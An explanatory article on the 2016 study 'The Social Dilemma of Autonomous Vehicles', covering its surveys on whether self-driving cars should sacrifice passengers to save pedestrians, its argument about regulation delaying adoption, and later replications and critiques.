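# "The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles": the 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan

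## The question the paper asked and what a social dilemma is

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, is a study of what people want self-driving cars to do in crashes where someone is bound to die. In six online surveys, respondents in the United States approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. They were happy for other people to buy these cars, but they themselves preferred a car that protects its passengers. They also opposed a law requiring the sacrifice, and the authors warned that such a law might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

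A self-driving car, which the authors called an "autonomous vehicle", drives without human help. They called a car "utilitarian" if it was programmed to minimise deaths in a crash, even if its own passenger dies. The name comes from utilitarianism, the moral doctrine that ranks actions by the total good and harm they do. The alternative is a self-protective car, programmed to save its passengers even if more people outside it die.

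Bonnefon and Shariff were psychologists and Rahwan was a computer scientist, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars*. In 2016 Bonnefon worked at the Toulouse School of Economics, Shariff at the University of Oregon and Rahwan at the MIT Media Lab. Shariff and Rahwan had known each other since 2012, when both worked in Abu Dhabi. According to Lester's *A study on driverless-car ethics offers a troubling look into our values*, Rahwan wanted to bring psychology into machine learning and cold-emailed Shariff, one of very few psychologists in the Emirates. They first met in person in a small driverless pod that ran along a magnetised path.

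In October 2015, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan posted an earlier version on the preprint server arXiv, under the title *Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics: Are We Ready for Utilitarian Cars?* It had three surveys instead of six, and its main result was that people seemed fairly comfortable with utilitarian cars. Their reluctance to buy one came fourth in a list of findings. The phrase "social dilemma", which was in the paper's title when it was published eight months later, appeared only in the preprint's discussion. There they called the situation both a challenge and an opportunity, since social norms in favour of such cars might soon form.

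### From the trolley problem to three crashes

The question comes from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about whether to let several people die or act so that one dies instead. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967 with the driver of a runaway tram, who can avoid five men on the track only by steering onto a side track where one man is working. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) describes the version most people now meet, in which a bystander next to a lever faces the same choice. Psychologists later turned these stories into survey questions and ran many experiments with them. They usually call sacrificing the one person "utilitarian", because it accepts a harm for a greater good.

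In the preprint, Bonnefon and colleagues proposed to borrow the method of trolley experiments, but they thought the existing results would apply poorly to autonomous vehicles. Those experiments involved a human bystander, so they had not asked whether people would buy a machine that makes such decisions, how they expect its makers to program it, or whether they would accept a law governing that programming. A more important difference for the 2016 paper is that the person who buys the car may die in it, while the bystander at the lever is safe either way.

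The authors drew three situations in which a car is about to hit someone and can either stay on course or swerve. *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the paper, reproduces the drawings.

- Staying on course kills several pedestrians; swerving kills one passer-by.
- Staying on course kills one pedestrian; swerving kills the car's own passenger.
- Staying on course kills several pedestrians; swerving kills the car's own passenger.

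The passer-by case is close to the classic trolley problem, since everyone at risk is outside the car. When the choice is between one pedestrian and one passenger, both options save the same number of lives. Saving the most lives conflicts with saving the passenger only when several pedestrians are at risk, and most of the survey questions are about this case.

### Why bother with crashes this rare

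The authors granted that such crashes look unlikely. But with millions of self-driving cars on the road, even very unlikely events will happen to somebody. (With invented numbers, if a car met such a crash once in ten million years of driving, a fleet of 200 million cars would meet twenty a year.) Programmers also have to decide in advance what the car will do, whether or not the situation ever arises. A human driver would have to react in a split second, and nobody expects a considered moral judgement. Programmers have plenty of time to deliberate, and *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, a later commentary by Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, concluded that this makes manufacturers responsible for doing so.

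Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan also expected these crashes to get far more public attention than their number would warrant, because they are so vivid, and therefore to strongly influence what people buy and what laws they ask for. The commentary has some evidence for this. When a driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot in May 2016, every major news organisation covered it, and Shariff and colleagues point out that none of the other 40,200 US road deaths that year got the same coverage. But the Tesla collided with a tractor trailer, and the crash involved no choice between victims. The coverage is good evidence that people notice when a new kind of machine kills someone, but weaker evidence about how they would react to a machine that had followed a rule about whom to kill.

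In a TEDxCambridge talk, published in transcript as *What Moral Decisions Should Driverless Cars Make* (2020), Rahwan gave a different answer to people who find the scenarios silly. He said they were taking the story too literally. In practice, the software will work with probabilities. Swerving one way slightly raises the risk to the passengers, while swerving the other way raises the risk to pedestrians. Such trade-offs can arise without a dramatic crash, and a case where somebody is certain to die is only the most extreme example. If Rahwan is right, it matters much less how often those extreme cases occur. The surveys, however, covered only those cases. The authors acknowledged that their scenarios left out uncertainty about outcomes, so the 2016 data cannot show whether people feel the same way about a small shift in risk.

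Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan wrote that whoever sets the rules for self-driving cars has three aims that may conflict: to be consistent, to avoid public outrage, and to avoid discouraging buyers. In the preprint, they argued that the third aim is moral as well as commercial, because self-driving cars could save many lives. They cited a consultancy's forecast that the cars would eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents. Nobody had measured this effect, but if the forecast is even roughly right, each buyer who stays with an ordinary car leaves the roads less safe than they could be.

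These aims can conflict. Suppose most people think the car should swerve into one passer-by to save several pedestrians. The obvious principle behind that judgement is to minimise deaths. But if the car can save the pedestrians only by swerving into a wall, the same principle requires it to kill its passenger, which may put buyers off. A manufacturer could make an exception for passengers and minimise deaths only among people outside the car. That rule is consistent, but it abandons the principle that made the first answer attractive, and people outside the car have good reason to resent it.

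### The definition

So far this is a problem for manufacturers and regulators. The authors' further claim was that it is a problem among the buyers themselves, and for this they took over a term from psychology. The standard definition is in Dawes (1980), *Social Dilemmas*, a review that they cite. A situation is a social dilemma if it meets two conditions:

1. Each person does better by the selfish choice than by the cooperative one, no matter what everyone else does.
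2. Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all choose selfishly.

One of Dawes's examples is a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon, during which the city asks residents to cycle or walk. Each resident is better off driving, because one more car makes no noticeable difference to the air and a cyclist still breathes everyone else's exhaust. But if everyone drives, they are all worse off than if they had all cycled.

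*The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013), which the paper also cites, has a looser first condition, under which the selfish choice has to be tempting only some of the time. This definition includes, for example, the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each driver's best move depends on what the other will do. The stricter definition is more useful here because it shows exactly what would have to be true of car buyers for their choice to count as a social dilemma.

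In the talk, Rahwan explained the idea with the example of English farmers who share a pasture. One additional sheep makes its owner a little richer and does no visible harm, but if every farmer adds one, the pasture fails. In this analogy, car owners are the farmers and public safety is the pasture. Rahwan added that with cars, there may be no individual making the selfish choice. A manufacturer might program its cars to keep its customers as safe as possible, and the cars might then learn to do this by shifting slightly more risk onto pedestrians, without any owner asking for it or knowing about it.

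### A worked example

In this example, which is not from the paper, N people each own one self-driving car, and all of them are pedestrians equally often. Each car carries one passenger and has an average of p crashes a year in which either that passenger or ten pedestrians must die, so the N cars together have an average of Np such crashes a year.

If all the cars are self-protective, those crashes kill 10Np pedestrians a year. Everyone is equally likely to be among them, so each person's yearly risk is 10p. If all the cars are utilitarian, the crashes kill Np passengers and each person's risk is p. In a city of a million people, with p at one in a million, self-protective cars lead to ten deaths a year and utilitarian cars lead to one.

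If one owner in the all-utilitarian city switches to a self-protective car, that owner no longer faces the risk p as a passenger. The switch also adds 10p to the expected number of pedestrian deaths, but this risk is spread over the whole city, so each person's share is 10p/N, or one in a hundred billion with the same numbers. Even with a full share of this added risk, the owner is safer overall as long as N is more than ten.

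The same goes for an owner whose neighbours have all switched already. Leaving out the tiny share of 10p/N, one owner's yearly risk of death looks like this:

| | Everyone else's car is utilitarian | Everyone else's car is self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| Own car is utilitarian | p | 11p |
| Own car is self-protective | 0 | 10p |

Whichever column the owner is in, the self-protective car is safer by p, which is Dawes's first condition. But if everyone chooses that car, the whole city ends up with a risk of 10p when it could have had p, which is the second condition.

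*The Commons Dilemma Game* (Dawes, 1973) describes an experimental game with the same structure. The paper opens with car owners deciding whether to pay for an anti-pollution device. In the game, ten players each get $20 for cooperating. A player who defects gets another $100, but for each defection the group pays a $120 penalty, split equally among the ten. Defecting therefore leaves a player $88 better off whatever the others do, but if all ten defect, they all get nothing.

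### What the example assumes

To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that each car has exactly one passenger, that the deaths are certain, and that both kinds of car meet these crashes equally often. Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that owners care only about their own survival, which is plainly false of many people. Dawes himself stressed that conscience and concern for others lead people to cooperate in situations that are dilemmas on paper. The second is that everyone already has a self-driving car. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan worry that under regulation, people who cannot get a self-protective car will go on driving themselves, and the example leaves this out.

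The most important assumption is that the people who buy the cars are also the people who walk in front of them. Suppose an owner walks only a fraction w as much as the average person. That owner's risk is 10pw if all cars are self-protective and p if all are utilitarian, so the owner is better off with all cars utilitarian only if w is above one tenth. With ten lives against one, then, the dilemma remains even if buyers walk a good deal less than other people. When fewer lives are at stake, buyers have to walk more for the dilemma to hold. With two pedestrians against one passenger, the owner benefits only if w is above one half.

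Owners below the threshold face no dilemma, because the choice that tempts them, a self-protective car, is also the one they are best off having everyone make. Somebody who walks everywhere and never rides in a car has the opposite interest, since they would lose nothing from utilitarian cars and could only lose from self-protective ones. If the population consists mostly of these two groups, they have a conflict of interest rather than a social dilemma. This cannot happen among Rahwan's farmers, because they all graze sheep on the pasture they are ruining.

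The paper's wording covers both possibilities. The text annotated by Science in the Classroom describes a social dilemma as a temptation to free-ride on "the best global outcome", but also says that people tend to agree "everyone would be better off" with utilitarian cars. The psychologist Joshua Greene, who wrote a commentary on the study for *Science*, accepted the label on the first, weaker ground. In MIT News' *Driverless cars*, he named the tension between self-interest and collective interest as the critical feature. That tension exists even if buyers are never pedestrians, because utilitarian cars would still reduce total deaths. The claim that everyone would be better off requires buyers to be pedestrians too. Otherwise, a rule requiring utilitarian cars would make buyers take on a risk for other people's benefit.

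## The six surveys and the argument about regulation

Bonnefon and colleagues ran their six surveys online between June and November 2015. The respondents were 1,928 US residents from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and each earned 25 cents. Every survey ended with an easy question about the scene the respondent had just considered, such as how many pedestrians were on the road. The authors dropped anyone who got it wrong, typically about 10% of the sample. Younger people and men were consistently more enthusiastic about self-driving cars, so the authors adjusted for age and sex in all later analyses.

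The figure of 1,928 probably counts only the people who passed the check. Three of the surveys have the same designs as the three in the October 2015 preprint, where the authors kept everybody. Those three surveys had 913 people in total in the preprint and 825 in the 2016 paper.

| Study | Respondents | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Sacrificing one passenger for ten pedestrians; how cars should and will behave |
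| 2 | 451 | The same sacrifice for 1, 2, 5, 20 or 100 pedestrians |
| 3 | 259 | The sacrifice when alone or with a companion; which car they would buy |
| 4 | 267 | Competing programs, for other people's cars and for their own |
| 5 | 376 | A law requiring the sacrifice, for human drivers and for cars |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car with and without such a law |

### Approval of the sacrifice

In Study 1, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians (95% confidence interval, 69% to 82%). Respondents then used a slider to rate how manufacturers should program the cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. When they rated how manufacturers actually would program them, the median was 70, and only 67% expected the car to sacrifice its passenger. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan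 pointed out that this reverses the usual worry in science fiction, since respondents, if anything, expected the cars to be less utilitarian than they thought the cars should be.

The medians make the agreement look a little stronger than it was. In the preprint, Bonnefon and colleagues gave averages for what appears to be the same survey, which come to 74 and 58 on the same scale. These are lower than the medians, presumably because a minority of respondents put the slider near the passenger's end.

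Only 23% of respondents in Study 2 approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of lives saved, and from five upwards it was strong, reaching about the level of Study 1. The low figure for a single pedestrian makes sense, since swerving then saves no lives overall. People might also favour the passenger when one life is at stake on each side. But respondents in Study 4 gave few points to a car that swerved into one pedestrian to save another, with its passenger safe either way, so part of the reluctance seems to be about swerving without saving more lives.

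Respondents also approved of the sacrifice, on average, when they imagined a family member in the car. In Study 3, some American respondents imagined being alone in the car, others imagined a co-worker beside them, and others a family member. Those who imagined a family member rated the sacrifice as less moral than those who imagined being alone (P = 0.003, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the companion made no difference). Even so, their average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, with a confidence interval of 54 to 66. Morita (2020), in *Consumers' Evaluation of Japan's Resource Policies*, adapted the scenario for a survey in Japan. In that version, the car is on a bridge when ten pedestrians appear in its path, and it can either hit them or swerve and plunge into the river with everyone aboard.

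### Which car they would buy

The same respondents also rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. In this scenario, a utilitarian car would kill them and any companion to save 10 or 20 pedestrians, while a self-protective car would kill the pedestrians instead. With a family member aboard, the median rating was 19 out of 100 for the utilitarian car and 50 for the self-protective one. The authors called this the first hint of a social dilemma. Neither car was popular, however, since even the higher median was only the middle of the scale.

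The preference for the self-protective car may not hold for people who imagined themselves alone in the car. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, noted from the chart of these results that this group slightly preferred the utilitarian car. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had fewer than 90 people, so a slight difference in either direction means little, and the main text of the 2016 paper has no separate test for this group. On Kahl's reading, though, respondents showed no preference for the self-protective car in the simplest version of the choice, one passenger against ten pedestrians. The 2016 paper's abstract doesn't mention this exception and says that participants would prefer to ride in cars that protect their passengers "at all costs".

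Kahl thinks the exception is particularly important because the average car carries well under 1.5 people, so most driving is done alone. This may overstate its importance, since people usually buy one car for all their trips. A parent who commutes alone and drives the children around at weekends may well choose the car with the children in mind. Morita and Managi noted in *Causes of Social Dilemma* that respondents in Study 3 were more willing to buy the self-protective car when they imagined a family member aboard than when they imagined being alone. So Study 3 is fairly good evidence that people want a car that protects their family, but much weaker evidence that they want one that protects only themselves.

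In Study 4, respondents divided 100 points among several programs for an autonomous car. They did this three times, to rate how moral each program was, how comfortable they were with it in other people's cars, and how willing they were to buy it. One program always swerved, killing the passenger to save ten pedestrians. It got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for willingness to buy. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan concluded that people praise such cars and welcome them on the road "without actually wanting to buy one for themselves".

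The preprint includes the instructions for what appears to be this survey, in which respondents divided 100 points among three programs: always stay on course, always swerve, and choose at random. A score of 33 is therefore an even split. It shows that a typical respondent no longer favoured the swerving car when it came to buying one, but not that they favoured the car that stays on course. In the preprint, Bonnefon and colleagues described buyers as "split" between the three. Respondents had to hand out all 100 points, so the scores don't distinguish somebody who would never buy any of these cars from somebody who would happily buy all of them.

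The strongest statistical result reported for Study 4 (P < 0.001) comes from comparing the purchase points for a car that kills its own passenger with those for a car that kills another pedestrian, each to save ten people. The passenger-killing car got fewer points, so respondents minded their own death more than a stranger's. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the comparison between other people's cars and one's own is more relevant to a social dilemma. In the preprint, that difference was in the expected direction, but the evidence for it was weaker (P = 0.03, with the one-pedestrian and ten-pedestrian versions combined).

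### A law requiring the sacrifice

If people want others to have utilitarian cars but don't want to buy one themselves, the usual remedy is a rule that binds everyone. The authors compared this to compulsory vaccination before children start school. Some parents object because they want to minimise what they see as a risk to their own child, even though this increases the risk to others. Studies 5 and 6 examined whether people would accept a similar rule for cars.

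In Study 5, either a human driver or a car's program could sacrifice the person in the car to save one or ten pedestrians. Respondents thought the sacrifice about equally moral in both cases, with a median of 70, but they were much less supportive of a law requiring it. They accepted such a law more readily for programs than for human drivers (P < 0.002), but average support stayed below the midpoint in every version. Support was highest when a program would save ten people, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46.

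In the preprint, Bonnefon and colleagues suggested several reasons why people might be more willing to bind a machine by law than a human driver. A computer can weigh the numbers instantly and will reliably comply, so nobody has to decide how to punish a disobedient driver. A law ordering people to kill themselves is also ethically troubling. When the researchers analysed respondents separately by whom they had pictured in the car, they found a significant human–machine gap among those who had pictured somebody else, but not among those who had pictured themselves (P = 0.37). The overall analysis did not detect a difference in the size of the gap between the two groups, so this is at most a hint that people are happy to regulate machines as long as someone else is riding in them.

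Respondents in Study 6 imagined riding alone, with a family member or with their own child. They rated whether the government had a duty to require cars to minimise casualties, and then how likely they were to consider buying a car with and without such a regulation. Support for the regulation was highest among those who imagined riding alone, with a confidence interval of 36 to 48. The median likelihood of buying was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it (P < 0.001). This is the largest gap in the paper and the main support for its warning that regulation could delay the adoption of autonomous vehicles.

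The drop from 59 to 21 is hard to interpret without knowing what respondents thought an unregulated car would do. The paper's main text says only that they considered a purchase "under no such regulations". In Morita's Japanese adaptation of the survey, respondents who rated an unregulated car were told that carmakers and consumers would choose whether the car minimised total casualties or harm to its passengers. If the Americans were told something similar, they could choose the unregulated car's rule themselves. The drop would then combine a dislike of the utilitarian rule with a dislike of losing that choice, and perhaps of government interference in general.

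A comparison with Study 3 suggests that much of the reluctance to buy the regulated car came from the utilitarian rule itself. The regulated car's median of 21 is close to the 19 that the utilitarian car got in Study 3, where the choice was between two cars and involved no law. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants, and the 19 comes from people who imagined a relative beside them.

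### "Necessary but also counterproductive"

From these results, Bonnefon and colleagues argued that regulation may be "necessary but also counterproductive". Spelled out, the argument is:

1. If manufacturers can sell both kinds of car, few people will choose the utilitarian kind, even though they would like others to.
2. A law could solve this by requiring all self-driving cars to be utilitarian.
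3. Most people seem to disapprove of such a law.
4. People also say they would be less likely to buy a car that is subject to it, so the law could delay the adoption of self-driving cars.
5. Delay costs lives, because self-driving cars would prevent many of the crashes that human drivers now cause.
6. These deaths may outnumber the lives that the utilitarian rule saves.

The authors considered the possible delay more serious than the public's disapproval. A government can pass an unpopular law but can't easily make people buy a car.

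The law may be necessary to get utilitarian cars onto the road, but most of the safety benefit comes from avoiding crashes altogether, which self-protective cars would also do without the law. Somebody who mainly wants fewer road deaths could accept every step of the argument and still conclude that there should be no such law, at least for now.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan did not quantify the trade-off, but an invented example shows how lopsided it could be. Suppose that full adoption of self-driving cars would save 30,000 lives a year in the United States, which is somewhat fewer than the forecast of 90% fewer accidents would suggest. Suppose also that the utilitarian rule would save another 100 lives a year. If the law delayed adoption by one year, 30,000 more people would die, and it would take 300 years for the rule to save that many. A one-month delay would lead to 2,500 more deaths,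 equal to the number of lives the rule would save in 25 years.

The law might put some buyers off for good instead of delaying everyone. If the lives saved are proportional to the number of self-driving cars, losing one buyer in 300 would mean about 100 more deaths a year, cancelling the whole benefit of the rule. In Study 6, the median likelihood of buying fell by almost two thirds. What people say they would buy can be far from what they do buy, but even if only a hundredth of that fall showed up in actual sales, the law would put off about one buyer in 150, twice as many as it takes to cancel the benefit.

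With these numbers, the conclusion would hold even if the survey exaggerated the effect enormously. The conclusion depends much more on the ratio of 300 to 1, which the paper does not estimate. If the cars saved 5,000 lives a year and the rule saved another 500, the rule would make up for a one-year delay in ten years. The rule might also save far more than 100 people a year if it covered the small shifts of risk that Rahwan described.

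In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, Bonnefon later cited calculations that support the step about the harm of delay. They indicate that allowing self-driving cars on the road as soon as they are safer than the average driver would save the most lives in the long term. *The moral psychology of AI and the ethical opt-out problem* extends the idea to other machines. Even the best moral program does no good if people refuse to use the machine that runs it, a problem the chapter calls the "ethical opt-out".

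The option to refuse may not last, however. If self-driving cars become normal and few people still want to drive, a law that would have deterred many early buyers might deter few later ones. The arithmetic is therefore a better argument for postponing the law than for never passing it, although buyers who expected the law might hold back anyway.

### From a slider to a delay

None of the six surveys measured a delay. In Study 6, people rated a purchase after reading about a crash in which the car could kill them, so they had just been thinking about being sacrificed. They had no such car to buy, and the paper mentions neither a price nor any information about how the car's overall safety compared with their own driving. Real buyers might learn that the regulated car is several times safer than driving themselves, and that the risk of being sacrificed is a tiny part of the remaining risk.

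A median of 21 on the slider also doesn't mean a 21% chance of buying, and it doesn't show when people would buy. Converting it to a delay in years would require a model of the car market. Shariff and colleagues later named two other obstacles to adoption, overreactions to accidents and the opacity of the cars' decisions, and neither depends on a law about sacrificing passengers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan did word their conclusion cautiously, writing that regulation "could" substantially delay adoption and that the resulting deaths "may" outnumber the lives saved.

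In Science in the Classroom's text of the paper, the authors acknowledged that Mechanical Turk workers are not necessarily representative of the US population, but added that research in experimental ethics relies largely on such samples and has found robust results. In the preprint's three surveys, the median age was 30 or 31. Younger people were keener on self-driving cars, so an older and more typical sample might be less interested in buying any, with or without a law. The authors also warned that the gap in Study 6 reflected opinion "at the very beginning of a new public issue" and might not last.

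Finally, they listed questions that their scenarios had left out by making every outcome certain. One was whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcyclist, given that its passenger is more likely to survive than the motorcyclist. Another was whether a buyer who knowingly picks one of several moral programs is to blame for the harm it does. This second question is relevant to Study 6, because people who could be held responsible for pedestrians' deaths after choosing a self-protective car might find a regulated car more attractive if it spared them that choice.

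## Later surveys and experiments that tested the finding

In 2016, the polling company Nikkei Research put the questions from Study 3 to about 18,000 people in Japan. Morita and Managi analysed the answers of the 14,829 who expressed at least a slight intention to buy a self-driving car one day. Like the Americans in the original study, respondents imagined riding alone or with company and gave ratings from 0 to 100.

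The results showed the same pattern as in the United States, but much more weakly. The average rating for the morality of the sacrifice was 59.4, a little above the midpoint. The average likelihood of buying was 38.8 for the utilitarian car and 41.9 for the self-protective one, a gap of about 3 points. Among the Americans who pictured a family member in the car, the medians for the two cars were 31 points apart. With this many respondents, the 3-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The self-protective car got the higher rating from 36.7% of respondents and the utilitarian car from 32.3%. The other 31% rated both equally, and more than half of them rated both at zero.

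Morita and Managi also compared each person's moral rating with their preference between the cars, because averages don't show whether the same people approve of the sacrifice and avoid the car that makes it. Among respondents who leaned towards the sacrifice as the more moral action, 3,952 preferred the utilitarian car and 2,489 the self-protective one. The conflict between morals and purchases that made the 2016 paper famous therefore applied to about one in six of all respondents. A social dilemma requires most buyers to be tempted by the self-protective car, even if none of them feel this conflict, but in Japan only a little over a third clearly preferred that car.

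Respondents' preferences in Japan also depended on who they imagined riding with them. Compared with riding alone, imagining a family member in the car shifted preferences about 6 points towards the self-protective car, and imagining a co-worker shifted them about 12 points. Together with the overall averages, these estimates imply that respondents who imagined riding alone preferred the utilitarian car by about 3 points. Kahl noticed the same exception in the American data. Oddly, co-workers had a larger effect than relatives. Perhaps people feel less entitled to give up a colleague's life than their own.

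### Would safer cars solve the problem?

In 2017, Shariff and colleagues proposed two ways to make utilitarian cars more attractive. They suggested shifting the discussion from how the cars would divide risk in a crash to how much safer passengers would be overall, because the cars would have fewer accidents. They also suggested appealing to buyers' wish to look virtuous.

As an invented example of the first proposal, suppose that the yearly risk of death is 100 in a million for people who drive themselves, 20 in a million in a self-protective car and 21 in a million in a utilitarian one. Somebody who compares the two self-driving cars sees that the utilitarian one is more dangerous. The proposal is to emphasize the drop from 100 to 21 instead. This might help to sell utilitarian cars if the law allowed no other kind of self-driving car, but if both are on sale, the self-protective car is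 still safer.

Morita and Managi thought their data contradicted the proposal. They had asked respondents how much accidents would rise or fall if all cars drove themselves. Other things being equal, people who expected a large fall rated the sacrifice about 5 points more moral than people who expected a large rise, but leaned about 13 points further towards the self-protective car. Morita and Managi suggested that people who trust the cars may be more convinced that a utilitarian car would sacrifice them, or may feel that buying a self-protective car is acceptable because it would so rarely have to choose. Either way, they concluded, the dilemma might persist until accidents reach zero.

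This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Morita and Managi compared people who already trusted the cars with people who didn't; they did not observe anyone changing their mind after hearing about safety. Their model explained only about 7% of the variation in people's preferences. The gap was wider among people with more trust because they were keener on the self-protective car, while their interest in the utilitarian one was about the same. People with more trust were therefore more willing to buy a self-driving car of some kind. This is good news for anyone who worries mainly, as Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan did, that people will go on driving themselves.

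The Japanese data give somewhat more support to the appeal to virtue. People who donated often and believed in helping those in need rated the sacrifice as more moral and were more inclined to buy the utilitarian car. These results concern the wish to help others, which is different from the wish to be seen helping them. Respondents who took pride in owning a car, and so might be expected to care about how it looks to others, were about 3 points keener on both kinds of car.

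Other studies also measured purchase intention by how much people would pay. Morita and Managi (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles*, used choice experiments and found that Japanese consumers would pay less for self-driving systems than earlier estimates for US consumers, and too little for such cars to win a meaningful share of the market. In China, Liu and Liu (2021), in *Selfish or Utilitarian Automated Vehicles?*, surveyed 580 people about self-protective and utilitarian cars. Respondents had a stronger intention to use the self-protective cars and would pay a higher premium for them, as the American results would suggest. Unlike the Americans, however, they did not differ significantly in their moral evaluations of the two. Liu and Liu also found little enthusiasm for either car, and concluded that lukewarm attitudes to self-driving cars are a more pressing problem than how to program them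 for rare dilemmas.

### Seeing the crash from the road

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in *Commentary: The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, objected that the American respondents had seen the crash only from the passenger's perspective. If respondents overlooked that they are also pedestrians, this limited perspective might explain the conflict between what they approved of and what they would buy.

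In their 2021 paper *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik tested the finding in three experiments with 300 people each. Some participants read that they were the passenger in a car about to hit ten pedestrians. Others read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians. In the first experiment, participants then divided a £50,000 budget between a car programmed to swerve, killing its passenger, and one programmed to stay on course.

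Participants who saw only the passenger's side put about £20,000 towards the utilitarian car and £30,000 towards the self-protective one, much like the Americans in 2016. Those who saw both sides put £40,000 towards the utilitarian car and £10,000 towards the self-protective one. They also judged the utilitarian car more favourably on moral grounds. A second experiment had similar results. In the third, participants rated their willingness to buy and ride in each car, and the preference again reversed when they saw both sides, even if they imagined a family member with them.

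These are large effects, but the new scenario changed more than the amount of information. Participants had to choose a program for a car that might be carrying them or might be about to run them over. Real buyers are rarely in that position, because when they are on foot, the approaching car belongs to someone else and the program they bought for their own car doesn't protect them. Participants who saw both sides were in effect choosing a rule for all cars, and in a social dilemma, people should favour cooperation when they choose for everyone. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people would like a world of utilitarian cars, but individual buyers would still be tempted to get a self-protective one.

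Martin, Kusev and van Schaik recommended that manufacturers show both sides in their advertising. This could work if buyers are less calculating than the theory assumes, but the effect would have to last until they buy a car. *Perspective-taking accessibility informs prosocial judgments in sacrificial scenarios* (2025), a follow-up on the same effect, notes that earlier studies tested only decisions made immediately after people read the scenario.

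Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, ran four experiments with a total of 1,390 people in Germany. Each participant took only one role, as a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer, and said whom the car should sacrifice. The researchers asked for a moral judgement and did not ask about buying. People in the passenger's role were consistently the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and people in the pedestrian's role were the most willing. In all three roles, the number of people at risk also affected participants' answers. In one experiment, a majority of those in the passenger's role thought the car should sacrifice them to save two or more pedestrians.

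If the German results also hold for Americans, showing Americans only the passenger's perspective probably made them less likely to approve of the sacrifice. That makes the high approval in 2016 more striking, unless people were just trying to look good. Mayer and colleagues checked for this motive in a fifth experiment, using a question that respondents could answer without revealing their opinion.

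The researchers asked 459 people to imagine being a pedestrian and say whether the car should kill its five passengers to save them, and 41.0% said yes. Another 921 people read the same statement beside one about their month of birth, and reported only whether exactly one of the two was true, or whether both or neither were. This answer doesn't reveal an individual's view, but because birth statistics show how many Germans are born in each month, the researchers could work out the share of the whole group that wanted to be saved. It was 40.1%, almost the same as when people answered openly. The check used only the pedestrian's role, so it is indirect evidence about people who imagine themselves in the car, but it makes it less likely that people in these surveys approve of self-sacrifice mostly to look good.

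### How utilitarian is the moral judgement?

Someone who would sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians may want to save as many lives as possible, or may think that a car's passengers should bear the danger it creates, however many passengers there are. Answers to the main 2016 scenario don't show which view a person holds, because both favour saving the pedestrians.

Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024), in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, conducted a representative survey of 1,317 people in Sweden. In their scenario, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car. If the car continues, it kills everyone inside, and if it swerves, it kills the pedestrians on a crossing. The researchers varied the number of people in each group from one to five. When nobody was to blame, respondents sacrificed the passengers in 78% of their choices. This share fell to 61% when the pedestrians were jaywalking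 and rose to 89% when they were children.

The survey supports the 2016 finding that people approve of sacrificing passengers, and its sample is much better than those from Mechanical Turk. But only 20% of respondents saved the larger group every time they had the chance. With one pedestrian on the road and nobody at fault, the average respondent wanted to spare the pedestrian unless the car carried about four passengers or more. Reluctance to swerve may explain part of this, since swerving killed the pedestrians in this scenario but saved them in the American one. Either way, some people who approve of a utilitarian car when it spares pedestrians might object when it kills one pedestrian to save two passengers.

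### Support for a law

If people would choose differently when they think about both roles, they might also be more willing to accept a law. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, investigated this with the veil of ignorance, a device best known from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people consider what they would want if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be. They ran seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants in total. One concerned policy on self-driving cars.

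In that experiment, participants first imagined an equal chance of being any of ten people, one passenger and nine pedestrians, and said what they would want the law to require of the car. Afterwards they answered a more conventional policy question without the veil. Those who had done the exercise favoured the utilitarian policy more than those who hadn't. So the opposition to a law that was clear in the 2016 surveys seems to depend partly on how people approach the question.

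Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, objected to the exercise, in which participants were told that they had a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the car swerved and a 9 in 10 chance if it stayed on course, and were instructed to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective". Under those conditions, swerving is the safer choice for the participant, so choosing it need not reflect concern for others. Martin and Kusev's team preferred their own scenario, in which people had what the team described as even odds of being a passenger or a pedestrian.

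The objection holds for the first answer, which is close to simple arithmetic. The second answer, given after the veil of ignorance was removed, is more important, and Huang and colleagues reported that neither probabilistic reasoning nor anchoring on the first answer could explain their effects. The alternative wording that Martin, Kusev and van Schaik used may not avoid self-interest either. It stated no odds, but a participant who reasoned that ten of the eleven people were pedestrians would have had the same selfish reason to prefer swerving.

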